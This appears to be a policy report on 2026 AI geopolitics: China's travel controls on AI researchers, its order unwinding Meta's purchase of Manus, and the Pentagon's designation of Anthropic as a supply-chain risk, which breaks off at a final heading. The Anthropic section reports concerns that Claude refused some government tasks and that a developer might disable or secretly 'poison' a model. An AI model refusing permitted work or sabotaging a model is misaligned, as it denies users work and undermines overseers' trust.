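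The draft catalogue would also widen the travel rules. Article 4 lets ministries stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving China, so each technology added to the catalogue would create new grounds for a ban. Companies face a related limit under outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe as China's first systematic regulation of such investment. The rules restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. They also cover cross-border technical guidance and training.

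### An engineer invited to a conference

If an engineer at a private laboratory, a Chinese citizen, wants to present a paper at a conference in Canada, the first obstacle may be her employer, which can refuse her leave or, if it holds her passport, keep it. The employer also has to consider what she will say there. Song and Guan advise companies to keep written records of such trips, set clear limits on the information staff may share, and check whether conversations, remote access to files or portable devices could count as transfers of controlled technology.

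The October draft does not control a researcher's talk on work that her laboratory has already published. But if she explains an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague over dinner, and the method is in the catalogue, she may have exported technology without permission. Under the Chinese regulation, the commerce ministry could bar her from leaving China again for the breach. American deemed-export rules treat conversations in much the same way, but they do not stop the speaker from travelling.

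People need a government agency's approval to travel only if officials consider them strategically important. The agency would probably have told them so directly, since Bloomberg's sources describe officials informing people individually. Bloomberg describes no application procedure, deadline or right of appeal. If the agency refuses, they may get no written reason and have no formal decision to challenge.

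A person who lacks approval to travel is not automatically under an exit ban. Song and Guan explain that border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. They are discussing public officials whose organisations must approve their travel, but private employees should be at least as well protected. A private employee might therefore get through the airport without the agency's consent, though she could lose her job or lead a ministry to order a formal ban.

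Immigration officers can also question a researcher who is leaving China. Article 3 of the regulation requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for leaving and lets officers ask for documents and electronic data. Whoever wrote her invitation is responsible for its accuracy. If she says she is going on holiday and officers find a conference programme on her phone, they can refuse to let her leave because she made a false statement.

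A formal ban on an engineer's travel would come from the commerce ministry or another State Council department, on the grounds of a technology breach or under the older security clause. If the department used the national security exception to avoid giving notice, she might learn of the ban only at passport control. Her employer's approval would not bind the ministries. She would also need a Canadian visa. Her husband might need separate permission to go with her, though Bloomberg's report on families concerned executives and founders more than ordinary engineers.

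Most engineers probably face only the employer's check and the border officers' questions. The few whom officials consider important face much more uncertainty, because they cannot read the rules of the body most likely to refuse them.

### Beijing's reasons and the risk of early departures

The Chinese government has given reasons for the regulation but not for the reported approvals. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), lists orderly border administration, travellers' rights, and national sovereignty, security and development interests. According to Song and Guan, officials said at a press briefing that the rules mainly filled gaps in protecting Chinese travellers, managing the entry of foreigners and regulating intermediaries. None of those is about technology leaks. The Cyberspace Administration of China said in September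 that the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, ABC News reported.

Outside observers paid more attention to the technology rule. Asia Times (2026) described the regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how, and the consultancy Trivium called it another sign of how seriously China takes the transfer of key technology. Bloomberg's sources similarly explained the approval requirement by saying that preventing technology leaks remained a key policy goal, but they did not necessarily connect the requirement with the Manus affair.

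The worry about leaks has some basis, given the move of some Manus employees to Meta and what RAND's specialists said about leaks through people. But the Manus employees changed jobs, and losing an employee is a much bigger loss than having one attend a conference abroad for a week. A strict approval rule could also deprive Chinese laboratories of some of what their researchers would have learned from foreign colleagues on such visits.

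Bloomberg warned in May and again in September that engineers with international ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Heise online also thought the controls could backfire. The more successful students expect to be, the more reason they have to leave, because success may put them on the list and now perhaps limit their families' travel too. Bloomberg also warned that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff.

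Beijing might accept driving away some students because the policy protects the most valuable current knowledge. A senior researcher may know how the next model works, while a new graduate knows few of a laboratory's secrets. The loss would come later, perhaps twenty years from now, because a young researcher who leaves China could draw others into the field in a new country, as the émigré chemists of the 1930s did.

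The controls could also deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Alexander Yen of Oxford University, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns that those who return can lose the freedom to leave again. Yen cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, scientists who came home after 1949 and later faced persecution in the Cultural Revolution. China still has strong attractions. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu found that his ideas had become marginal in America and his identity a source of suspicion. He left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 for China, where he got a lavishly funded institute.

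There is little direct evidence yet that the controls have stopped leaks or pushed people to leave. Leaks are hard to observe, whether they succeed or are prevented. Bloomberg's prediction about early departures is easier to test, but the approval requirement became public only in May 2026, and few students have had time to change their plans. The effect will probably appear first among Chinese researchers abroad, who can avoid the controls by not going home. Those still in China need a foreign job or university place before they can leave, and many have good reasons to stay, including well-paid work at laboratories close to the frontier.

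## Manus, the start-up that China ordered Meta to give up

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can carry out a whole task by opening web pages, writing code and delivering finished files. The company pays by the token to run the agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Manus的生存悖论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Manus does not train its own large models. The agent processed more than 147 trillion tokens in its first eight months.

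Manus is therefore a customer of frontier AI developers, not one itself. Its case still set a precedent for them, because the power China used to stop the sale to Meta also covers companies that train models. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), called the case the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

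Xiao Hong, the chief executive of Manus, had started one software company in Wuhan before Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology opened in April 2022. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, the Beijing company's engineers built the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28 percent of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, released the Manus agent in March 2025, at first by invitation only.

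That spring the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of its partners joined the board. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict investment in Chinese AI. The US Treasury was looking into the Benchmark deal, according to a Semafor report that Gordon cites. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Most of the China-based employees moved too, according to press reports Chambers relied on, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) mentions layoffs in China. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

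Gordon suggests that Manus may have moved to escape American scrutiny and to get Nvidia chips that export controls keep from Chinese companies. The chips probably mattered less, since Manus runs on other companies' models. The move seems to have helped Manus get around American restrictions, since Meta was able to buy the whole business about six months later.

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. Meta said the start-up would close its operations in China. Neither company disclosed the price. Most reports put it at about $2 billion, though some early estimates reached $2.5 billion.

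### The reviews and the order

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 8 January 2026 that it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

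In March, officials summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing, and the two then could not leave the country. Reports differ on how formal the restriction was. The Financial Times' sources described a ban, but according to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had given the men guidance not to leave rather than a formal exit ban. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on 26 March that they knew nothing about the restriction, according to a headline listed in 财新网's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry said much the same on 2 April. Few founders would defy such guidance while the government was investigating their company, so the difference is mostly a legal one.

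On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published a one-line decision. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, without naming Meta, according to an Associated Press report carried by OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) called the move a surprise. The decision came less than three weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing.

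A Meta spokesperson said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that the company expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". The statement does not make clear whether Meta thought Chinese law applied to an American company buying a Singaporean one. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reported that the parties had not followed Chinese procedures for exporting technology and data, but no Chinese authority has published a finding confirming this allegation.

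### How China reached a company in Singapore

Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the security review covers both. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how the review works. A foreign investor must notify the authorities before taking control of a Chinese business in certain fields, which include key technologies and important internet services. Control means owning more than half the shares, or having enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The planning commission hosts the review office and leads the review jointly with the Commerce Ministry. A full review can take 105 working days, about five months, and sometimes longer. If officials prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can order the buyer to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

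Manus still had several links to China. TechNode reported that two Beijing companies connected with it, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology and Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, remained active in April, despite the promised closure of its Chinese operations. The founders were Chinese, and engineers in Beijing had done the early development. Zhou adds that Manus reportedly depended on a lot of data connected to China.

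The published decision gives no reasons, so lawyers have had to guess how these links gave China authority over the sale. Chambers argues that officials treated Manus as one continuous project that began in Beijing and later moved its legal seat, so buying the Singapore company amounted to an indirect investment in a Chinese business. It cites the decision's reference to the "Manus project", a broader term than the shares of one company. But Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", which could simply mean the deal. The active Beijing companies are better evidence for the theory than this wording.

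The Commerce Ministry's other lines of inquiry produced no public finding. The case under the technology-export rules may have been weak. The relevant entry in the catalogue then in force covered technologies such as speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, which is much narrower than TechNode's description of core AI algorithms as restricted technology. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that officials chose a review they had never publicly used before over export controls and antitrust law. They may have chosen it partly because they did not have to show that any particular technology had left the country.

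The parties could not appeal, because under the Foreign Investment Law nobody can ask the authorities to reconsider a security review decision or challenge it in court. Chambers says the rules allow for consultation before a decision, which can lead to changes to a deal or approval with conditions, and infers that the prohibition probably followed failed talks. That is possible, but the decision does not show that any talks took place.

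China has no power to enforce such a decision in an American or Singaporean court. But it did have influence over the founders, the two Beijing companies, and investors such as Tencent, the Chinese internet company, which had sold their stakes to Meta. Singapore, where Manus had its legal home, did little to protect the company from Beijing and did not publicly resist. In July it said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to another headline listed by 财新网.

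The United States has intervened across borders in a similar way. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an American video app that became part of TikTok. The American investment committee later reviewed the purchase, and in August 2020 the government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets. Chambers calls this a mirror of the Manus case but acknowledges that TikTok had much clearer ties to the United States, including about 170 million American users. The American government also had to defend a later law against TikTok before the Supreme Court and put its reasons on the public record.

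### Technology or deterrence

Zhou thinks that China acted to keep advanced AI technology, data and skilled people out of American hands, and to stop a company from evading Chinese rules by moving abroad. Gordon doubts that Manus was especially important strategically and thinks its obvious attempt to become Singaporean mattered more.

Gordon's explanation fits the product better. 虎嗅网 notes that ChatGPT and the search company Perplexity quickly added agent features, and that a rival, Writer, overtook Manus on GAIA, a test of AI assistants. Meta was buying a capable team and a fast-growing business, but probably not a technical secret that American developers lacked. Beijing had also previously punished companies that defied or ignored its regulators. It stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after its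 New York listing in 2021.

Chambers, which is sympathetic to the order, also describes it as a warning. It complains that some teams use China's data, cheap engineers and cheap electricity to build a product, then move abroad and sell it to a large American company. If deterrence was the aim, the quality of Manus's technology mattered little, because the company was famous and founders considering the same route would notice what happened to it.

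### Separating Manus from Meta

Meta had already absorbed much of Manus by the time of the order. It had described the two teams as "deeply integrated", CGTN (2026) reported, and earlier investors had received their money. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. An internal memo used the term "sunsetting" for the end of Meta's own use of Manus, and the service continued for outside customers.

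On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported that the company would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the date of the Meta announcement. Those users had until 23 August to copy it. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in some places but did not say which ones. On 1 September the company resumed independent operations under Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao.

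The shares could be returned and data deleted in the separation, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from working with Manus for five months. Manus benefited too. By June its annual recurring revenue had grown from $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million, partly because of Meta's advertising system, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026).

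### The buyback price and the new owners

Reports on the buyback at first gave different amounts. In early June, Bloomberg reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cited a report by The Information that early investors planned to pay $2 billion. The $1 billion may have come from an earlier plan, or may have been only the part that the founders needed to raise.

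Later reports support the larger figure. 财新网's market sources put it at $2 billion, and Nikkei Asia reported a total close to what Meta had paid. The Financial Times reported that the buyers would value Manus at no less than $2 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. None of these reports cites a published contract, but $2 billion is the best estimate.

The reported buyers were Tencent and two venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), all of which had already invested in Manus. The Financial Times also named the company's management as a buyer. Benchmark, the American firm that invested in 2025, was not among the reported buyers. Tencent was to become the largest shareholder without gaining control.

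In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by two other Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice the reported buyback price. If that includes the new money, the existing shares were worth about $3.5 billion, so Meta gave up roughly $1.5 billion by selling when it did. The new investors would also have bought about an eighth of the company, too little for control.

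Chinese investors and Manus's management therefore appear to own most or all of the company, and no single shareholder is known to control it. It is less clear where the parent company is now based. In July, 钛媒体's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* relayed a report that Manus would keep operating through its Singapore company and would not merge into Tencent. But 可杨 (2026), in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, names Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as the parent that announced the October investment. The Information reported in June that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. The parent's legal seat may have moved back to Beijing, or the newspaper may have used "parent" loosely for the company that runs Manus's Chinese social media account. A source told Reuters that work on a Hong Kong listing would not begin before 2027.

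Manus depends partly on the United States, despite its Chinese ownership. Huxiu (虎嗅网) still listed Claude among Manus's models in October, so Anthropic or the American government could hurt the business by cutting off access. Manus can switch between models, which would limit the damage, but its customers might notice the change.

### Whether the founders can travel

Xiao can apparently leave China again. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban, and that Xiao had told employees of plans to return to Singapore soon. Regulators had also assured Manus that it could keep operating undisturbed once it had separated from Meta. On 8 October 联合早报's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that the authorities had lifted Xiao's border restriction.

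The Singapore newspaper used the word *biankong*, or border control, which suggests that officials had formally told border officers to stop Xiao. This fits the Financial Times' account of a ban better than the Wall Street Journal's account of guidance, although journalists may use the term loosely. Any formal ban in March would have relied on older law, because China's new exit regulation took effect only in September.

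Ji's position is less certain. The August report referred to the founders together, but the October headline named only Xiao. Ji is probably free to travel as well, because it would be odd for Beijing to keep holding the chief scientist after the company met its demands.

### Other founders and American investors

Founders of Chinese AI companies now have fewer ways to raise American money. If they stay in China, Gordon writes, they cut themselves off from American funding and chips, but if they move abroad, they can face scrutiny from Beijing when they try to sell the company or list its shares. Other Chinese companies had already found that a base in Singapore gave them limited protection. TikTok set up its international headquarters there and still faced a ban in the United States, and the clothing retailer Shein had not managed to list anywhere by the time of the Manus order.

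Beijing was also tightening its control over investment in companies that had stayed in China. Shortly before the order, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot AI and ByteDance had received warnings. Those two companies matter more to the AI race than Manus does because they train their own models.

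China's securities regulator is closing off another way for start-ups to move their ownership offshore, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Many Chinese start-ups set up a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, sell shares in it to foreign investors and later list it in Hong Kong, an arrangement called a red-chip structure. The regulator now wants companies to list as mainland Chinese companies instead, by issuing H-shares, so that investors own shares in a company that is subject to Chinese law from the start.

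These changes can discourage American investment even where it remains legal. A venture capital fund usually makes money when a start-up is sold or listed. The Manus order makes a sale to a large American company much less likely, and the securities regulator's policy complicates a listing through an offshore company. American funds also have to satisfy their own government before they invest. Some may still back Chinese founders, but they will probably want a lower price or a company with no Chinese operations.

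Chambers says nobody can tell in advance how far a founder must go to escape the Chinese review. Zhou advises that moving the headquarters or cutting staff in China is not enough if the company's technology, people, data or operations remain closely tied to the country. A company that starts abroad, writes its code there and never opens a Chinese office should be much safer than Manus was, and Gordon expects more founders to choose this route. Founders who keep their Chinese citizenship could still face an exit ban if they visit China.

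So far, most of the evidence about these effects consists of predictions by lawyers and journalists. Bloomberg expected the order to chill China's AI sector, but the October investment showed that Chinese funds would still invest large sums in a company Beijing had just disciplined. Xiao and Ji lost their deal with Meta and, for some months, their freedom to travel. They also ended up running a company that investors valued at twice what Meta had reportedly paid, which might make staying in China more attractive to founders who can raise enough money there.

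## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel the company to supply Claude without those limits, and in March it barred Claude from its systems as a security risk. It imposed the ban under two different laws, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results.

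### From the first contract to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed, and the facts Judge Lin set out in it were mostly undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

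Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was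 not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have broken a general policy. The dispute became public that winter through press reports, a long essay by Amodei and his interview with the New York Times.

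Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act at that meeting. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there and described the threat in a sworn account, which Lin noted the government did not dispute. According to Heck, Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services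 without the restrictions.

The threat was spoken and conditional, and Lin's order records no later step under the Act. Carrying it out would have been easier than demanding that Anthropic retrain the model, because the two restrictions on Claude Gov were contract terms and the government could have asked for the same model without them. But removing those terms would not have changed how Anthropic had trained Claude, so the model might still have refused some tasks.

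### The announcements of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

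A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

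The formal paperwork came afterwards. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

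### What the designation bars

Hegseth used a military procurement law and the 2018 supply-chain security law. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025. Differences between the two laws later mattered in court.

| | Military law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
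| What the government can bar | Supplying technology for the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through a contractor | An agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Warning to the supplier | No advance notice | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

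The secretary must consult procurement officials before making the written findings that the military law requires, and Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon must also notify Congress and explain which less intrusive measures it considered. It can exclude the supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or running weapons only after taking these steps. The 2018 law requires similar written findings, and the agency head must also specify which kinds of contract the exclusion covers.

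The designation binds Pentagon buyers directly and their contractors through Pentagon contracts, but it does not stop those contractors from using Claude in other work. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances that government lawyers gave in the California case. Contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon might forbid that by other means. The military law gives the defence secretary no power over other agencies' purchases. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity therefore went far beyond the law, and the government later conceded that no statute supported it.

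Unlike a seizure, the designation left Anthropic with its owners, directors, staff and model weights, and the company could still sell to anyone outside the covered work. The government gained no right to make it train or deliver anything. Hegseth's announcement that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months sounded like compulsion, but the company had already offered to help with a transition. A designated company can also look for customers and partners abroad, and governments in Europe and Asia offered to host Anthropic.

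### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the Washington appeals court could hear a challenge under the 2018 law. In California it challenged the designation made under the military law and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and to Michael's memo, which counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk. She also noted that the Pentagon had accepted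 the same restrictions for two years while giving the company high security clearances.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was public. The timing alone is weak evidence, since Anthropic's public criticism and its final refusal came in the same statement. The wording of the announcements and the memo is much stronger evidence, because officials cited the company's rhetoric as a reason for punishing it.

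Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected an important mistake in Michael's memo. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down Claude once the model is on Pentagon systems. To update Claude, Anthropic has to deliver a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

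The designation also failed under the military law. Lin read that law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had produced no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came not from the under secretary for intelligence but from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had just proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. According to press reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos by April.

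The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

The California ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. Government lawyers told the Washington appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In April, that court had refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

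On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote in the majority opinion that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also pointed to a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work as it needed.

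The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. That process was slow. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, and according to the docket, the company reported the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on 4 June.

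The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ. Under the 2018 law, a supplier can be "any person" and need not be an adversary, and the law covers attempts to "manipulate" a product's function as well as sabotage. The judges also gave different weight to similar incidents. One known refusal happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government's evidence about the military operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

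The majority's concern about training is harder to answer than Michael's original fear of remote interference, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour before delivery and tests cannot cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. Anthropic differed in refusing the contract term. If that refusal is enough for the law to apply, the Pentagon could use the law against any AI supplier that rejects its terms.

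Judge Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and said she saw no evidence of malice. The technology industry association CCIA also objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require that, so Anthropic may lose more business from customers' caution than from the legal ban.

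### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with the California ruling and precedent.

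The full court may well agree to hear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) reports that the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though. Clearinghouse still listed Anthropic's case as ongoing in mid-November, and for now the company remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, while the California ruling protects its business with other agencies. The government has been no more consistent in its wider dealings with Anthropic; in June it also restricted foreign access to two of the company's models.

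### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any developer that signs one will presumably have to accept it. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

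Amodei's memo is poor evidence of how much protection the safety layer gives, because he was criticising a direct competitor and the California order does not set out the terms of OpenAI's deal. The memo does suggest that OpenAI sought some safeguard while accepting the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

The availability of other suppliers weakened both Anthropic's bargaining position and the government's case for compelling it to cooperate. If many other companies are ready to help, as Hegseth said, it is hard to argue that national defence requires an order against one company.

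### Who should decide on military uses

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily remove the head of a private company. Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. That could be unworkable during an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

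Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, one of which it thought the product could not yet perform safely. It did not claim a right to approve military operations. Limiting use to what is lawful also offers weak protection where the law is out of date. Officials may be allowed to buy or collect many separate pieces of information about Americans because nobody could previously combine them all, and AI could make that practical. A supplier that allowed this use while waiting for Congress to act would be helping to build the system it objects to. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the appeals court, so support for its position was not limited to people suspicious of the armed forces.

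The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company. Anthropic accepted from the start that the Pentagon could do this, and Lin's ruling allows it. The argument does not justify punishing customers who have nothing to do with military work, and the government stopped defending Hegseth's attempt to do so.

The harder case is a contractor that builds Claude into a military system, because the Pentagon could then depend on a system subject to restrictions it never agreed to. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in preventing this, but Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably do so, and the Pentagon did not explain in its original decision why they could not. Those rules would have let it remove Claude from its systems without labelling an American company a potential saboteur.

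## The American export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026

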